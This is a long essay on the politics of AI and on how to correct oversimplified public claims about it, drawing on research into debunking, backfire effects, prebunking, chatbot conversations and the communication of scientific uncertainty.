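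Kayser-Bril also argues that AI cannot replace people on any meaningful scale, citing statistics that show European productivity has declined since 2020. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so it can't have caused the start of the decline. Productivity depends on adoption as well as on what AI can do.

### Divisions on the right

Hardly anyone on the American right says that AI is fake. Nicastro (2026) writes in *How AI Is Splitting the Right* that few people now doubt how sophisticated it is, and Kagan-Kans thinks nearly the whole conservative movement agrees. Conservatives have still reached opposite positions on what to do about it, so a shared view of what AI can do does not produce a shared policy.

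One camp on the right, which Nicastro calls the Skeptics, comes mostly from the religious and populist wings and includes Senator Josh Hawley and the Republican governors Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox. They fear that AI will displace workers, concentrate power in a few companies and harm families. They would limit children's access to chatbots and restrict data centres, but Nicastro finds them vaguer about jobs, because protecting workers from the market is an awkward subject for Republicans.

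Investors and technologists such as Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel oppose them, along with allies in Congress such as Senator Ted Cruz, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Many of these opponents argue that rules would let China take the lead. Cruz has said that if there are going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots", UnHerd reports. This argument assumes that AI will be powerful, that regulation would slow it down and that China would not slow down too. Someone can agree that AI will be powerful and still reject the other two assumptions.

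In February 2025 the venture capitalist Katherine Boyle proposed an alliance between technology companies and social conservatives. Under her proposal, technology would let parents work from home and give every child a patient tutor, and both sides would resist an overbearing state. In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, a summer 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, John Ehrett declares the alliance dead. He thinks it was bound to fail because conservatives see people as creatures with fixed limits who belong to particular families and places, whereas Silicon Valley treats limits as problems to solve.

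An investor told Ehrett that AI would create a great many small businesses. When Ehrett asked what kind, the investor said he meant AI replacements for call centres. Ehrett wanted to know what a single mother who lost her call-centre job was supposed to do that month. He also objects that the "race" with China, unlike the race to the Moon, has no agreed finish, so companies can use it to justify spending indefinitely.

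Some conservatives reject both camps. The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism* asks conservatives to build AI while keeping people in charge of decisions about law, liberty and livelihood. The essay responded to a quarrel in the spring of 2026, when more than 60 allies of President Trump urged him to require tests of powerful models before release. His administration had prepared a voluntary scheme, but on 21 May he called it off, saying he didn't want to weaken America's lead. The essay opposes both giving private companies a veto over the state and letting the state use its contracts to override every limit a company sets.

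Pro-family conservatives differ from accelerationists in tone as well as policy. In 2025, the first lady told technology executives to treat AI as they would their own children. Littlejohn replied in *The right's looming war over AI* that children's interests should come far above AI's. City Journal describes the dispute as an old American argument between Jefferson's virtuous farmers and Hamilton's ambitious financiers.

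It is hard to tell how large each faction is. The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* quotes a campaigner critical of the accelerationists, who estimates that the populist, pro-family and national-security wings make up more than 80% of Trump's base. In the same article Steve Bannon, who sides with the populists, says the accelerationists are by far the strongest on paper because of their influence in the White House.

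Conservatives who oppose data centres also have to prove that they are conservative. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), Humans First, chaired by a Tea Party veteran, calls itself a grassroots group fighting for an "America First AI policy". Conservative outlets have disowned it, and critics call it a front for the left, partly because people with anti-Trump signs came to its protests. Its spokesman answered that his movement had always grown by winning people over.

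The Democrats are divided too. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on new data centres. A progressive state senator who had called for a three-year pause is pressing her to sign a stricter law. In Congress, the progressive Greg Casar hopes to work with libertarian Republicans against surveillance.

### Who benefits from saying so?

Once listeners have placed a speaker politically, they often stop considering the claim and ask why the speaker made it. People who warn about AI are accused of advertising its power or seeking regulation that only large companies can afford, while those who doubt AI are accused of being unable to face the truth. Aftermath quotes Merchant's view that the excitement of early 2026 was an "industry-led hype cycle" meant to raise the value of AI companies before they went public. Mounk calls attempts to play down AI "little more than cope".

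A speaker's stake in a claim is good evidence of how far to trust it. Suppose a company with a real breakthrough announces it 90% of the time, and a company without one announces one 60% of the time. A listener who thought a breakthrough was 50% likely should raise that estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, after the announcement. If an independent tester also reports real breakthroughs 90% of the time but wrongly reports one only 10% of the time, the tester's report should raise the estimate from 50% to 90%.

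The company's announcement adds little evidence for the breakthrough, but it doesn't count against it. It would count against it only if companies made such announcements more often when they had no breakthrough. Readers who suspect the company would claim a breakthrough either way therefore have reason to wait for better evidence, but not to believe the opposite.

A speaker's stake in a claim matters most when listeners have to take the claim on trust, as with forecasts, private data and results that a company has selected. It matters much less once outsiders can check the claim. OpenAI had an obvious interest in announcing new mathematical results, but a proof checker gives the same result whoever submits the proof. NANDA stood to gain from recommending agents, but readers can see the error in its report's 95% figure from the report's own chart.

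Looking at people's interests also helps readers judge how many independent opinions there are. In January 2026 more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspicious similarities between their posts, which hinted at a coordinated campaign. If one organiser supplied the arguments, readers should count the posts as one opinion, though that wouldn't settle whether the bill was a good idea.

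Arguments from motive are weakest when they fit anything a person might say. If an executive says that AI is safe, critics can call it salesmanship, and if the same executive says that AI is dangerous, they can call it a boast about the product's power. Altman has said that many companies blame AI for layoffs they wanted to make anyway. This could be a frank admission that AI is replacing fewer people than headlines suggest, or an attempt to avoid blame for the jobs it does replace. His interest would explain either reading, so we can't use it to judge whether he is right.

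A better test of a speaker's sincerity is whether they give something up. *Republicans Are Paralyzed on AI, Met With Boos, and Slipping in Polls* (Rubin, 2026) quotes newspaper reports that Amodei called in September for a global slowdown in AI development, and that Altman suggested OpenAI might have to delay selling shares in order to focus on safety. A slowdown would be an odd thing to promote to investors who want growth, but a company near the front might gain if everyone had to slow down at once. Delaying a share sale or slowing down alone would be much more convincing than these statements.

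Some people can't believe that anyone would build a technology they think might destroy the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Kagan-Kans that newcomers conclude the executives are either psychopaths or insincere. But the executives may sincerely believe that somebody else will build it if they don't, even if that may be a bad excuse. Marketing also doesn't easily explain warnings from people with nothing to sell, such as Hinton, who left Google before giving his most prominent ones.

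Critics of AI have interests too. Jackson, a writer, describes watching the whole industry of writing shrivel. Workers in a threatened trade are the people most likely to notice falling fees and vanishing commissions, so the essay is good evidence of what is happening to writers' work, even if some readers might dismiss it as self-interested. It is weaker evidence about whether AI will cure diseases.

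Kagan-Kans compares the left's view of AI with conservatives' dismissal of climate change. The comparison is fair for people who insist that AI cannot do something it has already done. But researchers who agree on what AI does today disagree widely about what it will do in ten years, so it is unfair to treat doubt about a forecast as denial.

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation have wealthy backers, so funding is not a reliable guide to who is sincere. According to Gage, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to a political network that opposes state regulation of AI, and OpenAI's president and his wife gave another $25 million. But in the 2026 midterms, committees that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, more than the $27.9 million spent by the industry's side.

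### Do political values decide what people believe?

The best-known research on this question predates chatbots. In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan, Donald Braman and colleagues surveyed more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. They gave only some respondents a short, balanced account of its possible risks and benefits.

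Among people who had read nothing about nanotechnology, political values made little difference to their views of it. Among those who had read the same balanced account, people who favoured free markets and traditional authority became more positive about it, and people who favoured equality and collective action became more worried. Kahan and colleagues call this cultural cognition, the tendency to fit beliefs about risk to the values of one's group.

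Their second study, *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), examined whether people disagree because they understand too little. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested 1,540 American adults on basic science and on reasoning with numbers. Those with the best scores were the most divided, though they should have agreed most if ignorance were the problem. High scorers were less concerned about climate change than low scorers on one side and more concerned on the other.

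The second study is a survey, so it can't show that scientific knowledge causes division. Sander van der Linden, in *A Conceptual Critique of the Cultural Cognition Thesis* (2016), argues that the theory comes close to the claim that people with opposing political views disagree about political issues. Druckman and McGrath (2019) point out that people who want the truth would also drift apart if they trusted different experts. The difference matters because someone who trusts the wrong source might change their mind after hearing from a better one, while someone defending an identity might not.

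Nanotechnology also didn't become as divisive as the 2009 experiment might have suggested. Using large national surveys, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found that better-educated and more scientifically literate Americans were more divided on climate change, stem cells and human evolution, but found little sign of this pattern on nanotechnology or genetically modified food. An experiment can show that a subject could divide people, but this usually doesn't happen unless politicians and campaigners make the subject divisive.

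Claims about AI capability had only partly become economic and political positions by late 2026. Party affiliation was a poor predictor of whether someone was worried about AI. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats (50% and 51%) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The headline of ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) describes a president at odds with his own party, and the article reports that voters are sceptical of both AI and data centres.

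The partisan gap is larger on data centres. The full title of one forum post, *US liberal and conservative voters hate AI and data centers*, adds "in roughly equal amounts". But a comment on the post cites 2026 polls by Pew, Gallup and Reuters/Ipsos and puts opposition 10 to 20 percentage points higher among Democrats. Both descriptions can be defended, since a majority in each party may dislike data centres even if the majority is larger among Democrats.

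In a June poll, 49% of respondents supported a moratorium on new data centres and 16% opposed one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Only 8% of those who opposed data centres knew of one near their home, so most were not objecting to a local nuisance. Many people seem to see the buildings as a symbol of AI in general. The remaining 35% of respondents were neutral or unsure about a moratorium, and a party could persuade them most easily.

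In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of midterm voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This shows that the subject has become prominent, but not that AI decided the elections, because a voter can call several issues major and might have voted the same way without any of them.

If the parties do take opposite sides, they may come to disagree about facts as well as policy. A White House official has already told Axios that "Democrats want to stifle innovation", in response to a pause that many Republican voters would probably support. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Day (2026) urged readers of The American Conservative not to let polarisation stop them from thinking carefully about the technology.

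### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics suspect that warnings about extinction serve AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. This is an argument from motive, but if they are right, people who hear about extinction should become less concerned about problems such as bias and job losses. Researchers can test that prediction whatever the companies intend.

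Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, as a cause of present harm or as a source of benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

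In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. People were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with. This is good evidence that worrying more about one danger does not make people worry less about another.

However, reading a few headlines is not much like following years of news coverage, and talk of extinction could affect more than public concern. Newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time, so attention to extinction may leave less room for biased software even if voters care about both issues. Hoes and Gilardi did not study editors or legislators. Schneier and Sanders similarly fear that attention to data centres is obscuring the political and financial power of the companies that build them. The experiments did not test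 that either, but they give some reason to doubt that voters who are angry about a data centre will care less about the company that owns it.

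## Does correcting an oversimplified account work?

People who want to correct a public misunderstanding usually start by supplying the information they think the public lacks. Researchers call the assumption behind this the deficit model: people reject expert accounts because they are uninformed, and will accept them once informed.

Genetically modified (GM) food is a close parallel to AI because it was also a new technology that experts and the public viewed very differently. In a Pew Research Center poll, 88% of American scientists thought it was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public, the widest gap on any issue in the poll. If the deficit model fully explained that gap, teaching people some genetics should have closed it.

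Researchers stopped treating the model as a full explanation because knowledge often predicts people's views poorly. In Kahan and colleagues' study of climate change, the people who knew the most science were the most divided. In surveys in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, people who knew more about GM technology did view it more favourably, even after allowing for education and general knowledge of science. But a preference for natural food was roughly two to four times as strong a predictor of their views.

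Information could still be one influence among several, and experiments can measure how strong it is.

### How much a correction changes

In a typical experiment, volunteers read a false claim, some then read a correction, and everyone rates how strongly they believe the claim. Suppose people initially rate "95% of companies' AI pilots fail" at 30 on a 100-point scale. They rate it at 70 after reading a news story that repeats it, and at 50 after reading a correction. The correction lowered belief by 20 points, but belief is still 20 points higher than at the start.

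Psychologists call this remainder the continued influence effect. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for it in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. People either never properly fit the correction into their understanding of the subject or fail to recall it later.

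An influential 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 245 results from 75 studies and concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science "were, on average, not successful". *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average effect in that meta-analysis was d = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Here d is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations, and 0.11 is very small.

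But Chan and Albarracín calculated this average by counting what corrections achieved as positive and what they failed to achieve as negative, so it does not measure how far corrections lowered belief. In the example above, +20 and −20 would average to zero, although the correction removed half of the added belief. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

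In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracín (2025) estimate the effect of corrections alone at d = 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. At that size, the average person who saw a correction would believe the claim less strongly than would about 65% of the people who did not see one. Simmons gets 0.48 from the same data by a slightly different method, but advises against quoting any of these numbers because the studies are too different for their average to mean much. That seems too strict for judging only whether corrections usually help, but he is right that neither figure predicts how well a particular correction will work.

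Chan and Albarracín defend the combined measure partly because it uses more data, since only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities. They also found signs of publication bias. Studies in which corrections failed seemed to be missing, as did studies in which the misinformation left little trace. The combined results looked more balanced, but two opposite biases can cancel out on a graph. If researchers have left failed corrections unpublished, the true effect is smaller than 0.39 by an unknown amount.

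According to Butler and colleagues, 18 of 52 later papers cited the meta-analysis as evidence that correcting scientific misinformation does little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín recounted and accepted only six, partly because they excluded papers that referred to the "debunking effect". But their own abstract used "debunk" in a technical sense that readers could hardly have guessed, so the misunderstanding started at the source, as it did with the 95% figure for AI pilots. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) re-ran the original analysis in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and confirmed its main results, which tests the calculations but not whether the average was worth calculating.

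The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Albarracín and one of her critics, Briony Swire-Thompson, are both authors of the consensus statement, which appeared two weeks later. It concludes that debunking generally reduces false beliefs but does not eliminate them.

### What makes a correction work better

Corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong, according to van der Linden and colleagues. Simply stating that more than 5% of AI pilots succeed would therefore probably do less good than explaining what the 5% was a share of.

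In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful*, Chan also recommends making the audience more familiar with the topic and keeping discussions of science away from politics. If a topic is already polarised, she says, the correction "must" match the politics of the people who receive it. "Must" is too strong, because the advice comes from comparing studies, and studies of detailed or politically sympathetic corrections may differ from the rest in other ways. A direct test in *Processing political misinformation* found that the source of an explanation mattered less than the researchers had expected.

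If polarisation makes corrections less effective, that is a reason to correct claims about AI early, before opinions about it follow party lines more closely.

The form of a correction seems to matter little. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared several formats in four experiments and stated the result in their title, *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. Van der Linden and colleagues cite similar findings that rude corrections worked as well as polite ones and that it made no difference whether the myth or the fact came first. Whether people read the correction at all mattered more.

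Corrections often don't work, because people who are inclined to believe a claim tend to avoid corrections of it. Checking a claim also takes much longer than repeating it. Fortune's headline about AI pilots appeared in August 2025, and Wiblin's podcast rebuttal came out eight months later. The delay matters because people tend to find a claim more believable each time they encounter it, and the first few encounters have the largest effect.

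Even a successful correction loses its effect over time. One study found that some of the benefit lasted for up to two years, but belief in the original claim usually returns gradually as people forget the correction, or forget that it came from someone they trusted. A publication that corrects a popular claim about AI only once should expect the claim to resurface.

### The fear of backfire

Some writers hesitate to correct a claim for fear of strengthening belief in it. This fear comes in large part from experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. In the first, 130 American students read a mock news article quoting President George W. Bush, whose words could suggest that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added that an official report had documented the absence of such weapons. A later experiment used the same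 design to test a correction of Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue.

| Claim | Group | Agreed, no correction | Agreed, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons (2005) | 33 conservatives | 32% | 64% |
| Iraq had the weapons (2005) | 97 others | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts increased revenue (2006) | 60 conservatives | 36% | 67% |
| Tax cuts increased revenue (2006) | 136 others | 31% | 28% |

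Agreement among conservatives roughly doubled in both cases, which the researchers called a backfire effect. But the first result is based on only 33 conservatives. If half of them saw the correction, the increase amounts to about five students, and its rough 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 64 percentage points. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006 with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the claim. In another experiment, liberals who read that Bush had not banned stem cell research did not significantly change their minds, but they did not become more convinced that he had either.

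Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections on 52 issues, including polarised ones on which a backfire seemed most likely, and none backfired. *Processing political misinformation* found no backfire in two further experiments, and van der Linden and colleagues now describe the effect as fairly rare. It may still happen with particular people and subjects, but that is a poor reason to leave a false claim uncorrected.

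A second version of the fear is that repeating a myth to deny it makes the myth more familiar, and therefore more believable. An experiment with vaccine myths found this effect in 2017, but *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failure to replicate it. A writer can probably print the 95% figure and explain what is wrong with it without making it more believable.

Correcting a person's belief will not necessarily change their politics. According to van der Linden and colleagues, misinformation has large effects on what people believe but much smaller ones on their attitudes and intentions. The same may well be true of corrections. A person who learns that the 95% figure was wrong may still oppose AI for reasons that never depended on it, such as low wages or the power of large companies.

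### Lessons from genetically modified food

Information may also fail if people think they already have it. In a 2019 study, researchers asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, then gave them 15 true-or-false questions about science, including five on genetics. Stronger opponents got lower scores but rated their own understanding more highly.

The pattern is real but easy to exaggerate. Opposition was measured on a seven-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a score 1.35 points lower on a test scored from −45 to +45. The most extreme opponents therefore scored about 8 points lower, on average, than people with no objection. Opposition measured this way accounts for only about 4% of the variation in test scores, so many strong opponents must have known more science than many supporters. The pattern also appeared for gene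 therapy. It was weaker in France and Germany, and it was not statistically significant for climate change. A survey like this cannot show whether ignorance causes opposition.

People could easily misuse the finding to dismiss strong critics of AI or strong enthusiasts. The researchers had a standard for judging opponents of GM food, because most scientists agree that it is safe. Experts have no similar agreement about where AI is going, so an extreme forecast is not in itself a sign of ignorance.

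The same researchers suggested that people may have to recognise the gaps in their knowledge before teaching can help them. A different team found that teaching worked without this step. They recruited 231 American undergraduates for a five-week online study and randomly assigned them to learn about either nutrition or genetics and genetic modification (GM). The lessons ran for three of the five weeks and took about 20 minutes a week. The team did not tell students in the GM lessons whether GM food was safe, and encouraged them to make up their own minds.

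| Average score | GM lessons, before | GM lessons, after | Nutrition lessons, before | Nutrition lessons, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of GM food | 4.60 | 5.06 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Perceived risk of GM food | 3.67 | 3.07 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Knowledge of GM technology | 4.77 | 6.32 | 4.48 | 5.20 |

The results matched what the deficit model predicts. By the end, the students who had taken the GM lessons viewed GM food about 0.4 standard deviations more favourably than the others and were more willing to eat it. Those who knew the least at the start learned the most, and students who began with a low opinion of GM food changed their views about as much as anyone else.

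The main analysis included only 160 students, who took part for course credit, and the last measurement came a week after the final lesson. A separate test of their automatic associations with GM food showed no change. GM food also has little to do with party loyalty, which probably made the students easier to teach.

The researchers think it helped that the lessons were neutral, because earlier attempts to persuade people that GM food was safe had made opinions more polarised. They did not test a persuasive version, so this is a plausible guess. If it is right, an article that explains how METR measures a time horizon may do more good than one that calls the graph overhyped or alarming.

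### Asking people to explain

A quicker method would be to let people discover for themselves how little they know. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and three colleagues asked people to explain in detail how a policy they had opinions about would work. Afterwards, people felt they understood the policy less well, and their opinions became more moderate. Listing reasons for their opinions did not have this effect.

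The idea is attractive because it is easy to try. One could ask a person who expects AI to abolish office work to describe, step by step, how a particular office would manage without its staff. One could also ask someone who is sure that nothing will change for a similar step-by-step account.

The result has not held up. FORRT's online replication atlas entry, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists two failed attempts to repeat it. In the first, Crawford and Ruscio ran three preregistered experiments with 306, 405 and 343 people. As in the original study, explaining a policy made people less confident that they understood it, but none of the key effects was statistically significant. Walker and colleagues also failed to find the effect in 2023. People probably do overestimate their understanding of complicated subjects, but showing them this doesn't reliably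 make them more moderate.

This isn't evidence against teaching people how something works. The students in the GM experiment received new information about a mechanism, while the people in Fernbach's experiments mainly found out that they couldn't explain one themselves.

### Warning people in advance

Since corrections tend to arrive late, some researchers prefer prebunking, which means warning people about a misleading claim or technique before they encounter it. A prebunk usually tells people that someone may try to mislead them, then explains the flaw in the argument. The theory behind it is called inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine that contains a weakened virus.

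*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes two experiments on misinformation about climate change. The researchers explained a misleading style of argument to some people before showing them misinformation that used it. The misinformation distorted other people's idea of how much climate scientists agree, but the explanation prevented this, even though it never mentioned the particular claims that followed.

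That feature would be especially useful in the debate about AI, because the claims change every month while the ways of misleading people stay much the same. A reader who has learned to ask what a percentage is a percentage of could have questioned the 95% figure on the day it appeared, without waiting for Wiblin to do so.

According to van der Linden and colleagues, the effects of inoculation last for at least a week, and for three months or more if people get short reminders. Prebunking videos on YouTube also made viewers better at recognising manipulation. But hardly anyone has tested the method outside the laboratory, and the field studies they reviewed did not measure whether people shared less misinformation. Van der Linden and his co-author Jon Roozenbeek ran the YouTube study and several others, so their favourable view of prebunking is not independent.

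The main criticism is that warnings make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested several kinds of intervention, including fact-checks and media-literacy tips, on 2,008 people in the United States and 2,147 in Poland. In the American sample, the "accountability strategy" lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 on the study's scale and in true ones by 0.11. The "decontextualized approach" lowered belief in false statements by 0.14 and in true ones by 0.13, so it hardly helped people tell them apart.

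Even the better of these two could do more harm than good if most of what people read is true. If someone reads nine true statements for every false one, and the effect on each is the same as in the study, belief in the true statements would fall by a total of 9 × 0.11, or about 1.0, while belief in the false one would fall by 0.35. Whether that loss outweighs the benefit depends on how much damage the false statement would have done.

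Van der Linden and colleagues answer this by citing a meta-analysis in which inoculation improved people's overall ability to distinguish true from false. They also point out that an experiment can make people suspicious by showing them mostly false statements, and that feedback on their judgements reduces this problem. They add that a little extra doubt may be healthy, since reputable publications also print sensational headlines.

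The specificity of the warning probably matters too. A general warning that AI companies exaggerate would have helped readers in October 2025, when Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. The same warning would have misled them in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a real proof about unit distances. Advice to check whether independent mathematicians had examined the result would have helped readers both times.

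### Conversations with a chatbot

Unlike an article, a chatbot can tailor a correction to each person's reasons for a belief. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a short written conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

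This is an impressive result, since many had thought such people impossible to persuade, and it is consistent with the finding that detailed corrections work best. In a 2025 follow-up, the same researchers varied the model's instructions and found that the facts and evidence it presented accounted for most of the effect. But the believers in the study had agreed to take part and finish the conversation, and outside an experiment, the people who most need such a conversation may be the least likely to start one.

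Chatbots have two disadvantages as a source of corrections about AI. A reader who suspects AI companies of exaggerating has reason to distrust their products' answers about AI, even correct ones. And a model that doesn't search for recent information may confidently describe the abilities of an earlier generation of models.

Conspiracy theories also differ from opinions about AI, and messages about AI have had mixed effects. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made people more worried about catastrophe, but none of the short texts that Field gave to AI experts changed their opinions significantly. In both cases the researchers tested arguments and ways of presenting the subject. To test corrections, they would have needed to measure a specific mistaken belief, such as one about how much water a chatbot uses, before and after giving people the right figure.

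### Claims that are true but incomplete

Most of this research concerns false claims, but many oversimplified accounts of AI contain no false statement. METR's first trial did find that developers took 19% longer with AI, and GPT-6 Astra did score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. These results can still mislead people who do not know that the tools in the trial were old, or that the score depended on OpenAI's own harness.

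Accurate but misleading claims can do at least as much damage as false ones. Van der Linden and colleagues describe an early 2021 Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline accurately reported the death and the investigation by health officials, but nobody had evidence that the vaccine had killed him. The article became the most shared story on Facebook that quarter, and researchers estimate that it harmed attitudes to vaccination much more than the false claims that fact-checkers had caught.

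Some findings probably carry over to cases like this. Claims continue to influence people after a correction because people don't fit the correction into what they know, or because they forget it, and neither reason depends on the original claim being false. A qualification added later may be even easier to forget than a retraction, because the original claim remains true and people keep hearing it. Detail should help for the same reason as before. A reader who learns about the two harnesses can explain both of Astra's scores and doesn't have to decide which one is a lie.

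Correcting a false claim works if people believe the claim less, whereas correcting an incomplete one works if they still believe it but stop drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who hears about METR's later data should still accept that the first trial found a 19% slowdown, but should no longer expect the same slowdown from current tools. Researchers who measured only belief in the 19% figure would conclude that this person had learned nothing, and would count the correction as a success if someone came to think METR had invented the figure.

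For that reason, the side effect that critics of prebunking worry about is a greater danger here. Correcting a false claim too forcefully may make people doubt other claims that are true, but if the claim is only incomplete, they may reject the claim itself. The description of Wiblin's podcast called the 95% statistic "100% wrong", which could easily leave a listener thinking that most of the pilots had succeeded. The report's chart did not show that either.

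*Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found that corrections were more effective when presented as fact-checks than as scientific disagreement, so writers may be tempted to use the fact-check label even where it doesn't fit. It does fit a correction of Weil's claim about the Erdős problems, which was false. But researchers who know the evidence still disagree about whether we can learn much about ordinary office work from METR's time horizons. Calling a correction on that question a fact-check would be another oversimplification, even though describing it as a disagreement will probably persuade fewer people.

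## How much technical detail should a public account carry?

Corrections tend to arrive late and their effects tend to fade, so it is better to put the important details in the first account. But a writer still has to leave most of the details out. A note by one METR researcher on how people misread time horizons lists eleven limitations, and few newspaper readers would finish a story that covered them all.

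A working rule is to keep a detail if dropping it would change the reader's conclusion or decision. Which details to keep therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. The table applies the rule to METR's time horizons for two readers, one who wonders whether AI is improving quickly at software and one who is deciding whether to give a model a particular job.

| Detail | Is AI improving quickly? | Can a model do this job? |
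|---|---|---|
| Most of the tasks are software or research | Keep | Keep |
| The model succeeds only half the time at that task length | Drop | Keep |
| A model's true horizon may be half or twice the estimate | Drop | Keep |
| A different way of averaging would raise the human times by about 25% | Drop | Drop |

The first reader doesn't need to know about the 50% success rate, because 80% horizons have grown about as fast, but the second would make a bad decision without it. Neither needs the averaging method, because 25% is small compared with the other uncertainties. METR's researcher reasons similarly about GPT-2, a model from 2019, saying it hardly matters whether its horizon was half a second or three seconds because the long-run trend is much the same.

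Readers who aren't told that evidence is weak tend to respond as if it were strong. In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, researchers at Cambridge told some people that the evidence for a claim was of high quality, told others that it was of low or uncertain quality, and told a third group nothing about its quality. The third group responded much like the first. A low or uncertain rating made people trust the information less and rely on it less in their decisions, so a writer should include it. Adding the reason for the rating made no further difference, so a short account could often leave the reason out.

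The rule's main weakness is that a writer has to guess what readers will conclude, and someone who knows the subject well may guess badly. Asking a few people to read a draft and say what they took from it would help. If an article will reach both readers in the table, it seems sensible to keep the detail the second one needs, because a mistake would harm that reader more.

### The case against nuance

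The sociologist Kieran Healy made the best-known case against nuance in *Fuck Nuance*, a 2015 conference paper published in *Sociological Theory* in 2017. He argues that theories are useful because they leave things out. Nobody could form the idea of "furniture" without ignoring the differences between chairs and tables. Someone can always object to any theory that things are more complicated, so the objection carries very little information.

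Healy describes three traps. Some scholars pile up description until no general claim is left. Others keep extending a theory until no evidence could count against it. Still others treat their feeling for complexity as proof of their own sophistication. In each case, scholars add something to an account without any rule for how it relates to the rest.

Plenty of writing about AI is too vague to test. "AI is powerful but imperfect, and its effects will depend on how society uses it" is true of almost any tool, and nothing that happens could refute it. Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise American productivity by 0.66% in ten years may well be wrong, but we can check it against the productivity data.

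However, some details make a claim easier to test. Nobody can check "AI can do a week's work" without knowing which model did what work and how often it succeeded. Healy's argument is a good reason to cut qualifications that only soften a claim, but not those that make it specific. He would probably agree, since he says he is writing about theory in American sociology and that whether a fine distinction is useful depends on where people make it and for whom.

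A second objection is that people can use uncertainty to delay action. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how tobacco companies kept the link between smoking and cancer looking unsettled long after the evidence was strong. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Some of the scientists who had helped the industry later cast doubt on climate change. The tactic does not require false statements, because there is always more research to do. An AI company could use it to put off regulation, and an opponent of AI could use it to keep a helpful medical tool out of hospitals.

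In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) review studies in which people read about health risks. Reports that researchers disagreed, or that their findings conflicted, often lowered trust, whereas margins of error usually had little effect or a positive one. A campaign seeking delay would therefore do better to publicize a dissenting expert than to emphasize margins of error.

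The best reply to someone who cites uncertainty as a reason to wait is to say whether it affects the decision. Suppose economists expect AI to eliminate between 20,000 and 60,000 jobs in a region, and its government would set up a retraining scheme if losses exceeded 10,000. The estimate is very uncertain, but every figure in the range is above 10,000, so the uncertainty is no reason to wait. A determined campaign could still quote only the 20,000, but readers would be able to see that even this figure justifies the scheme.

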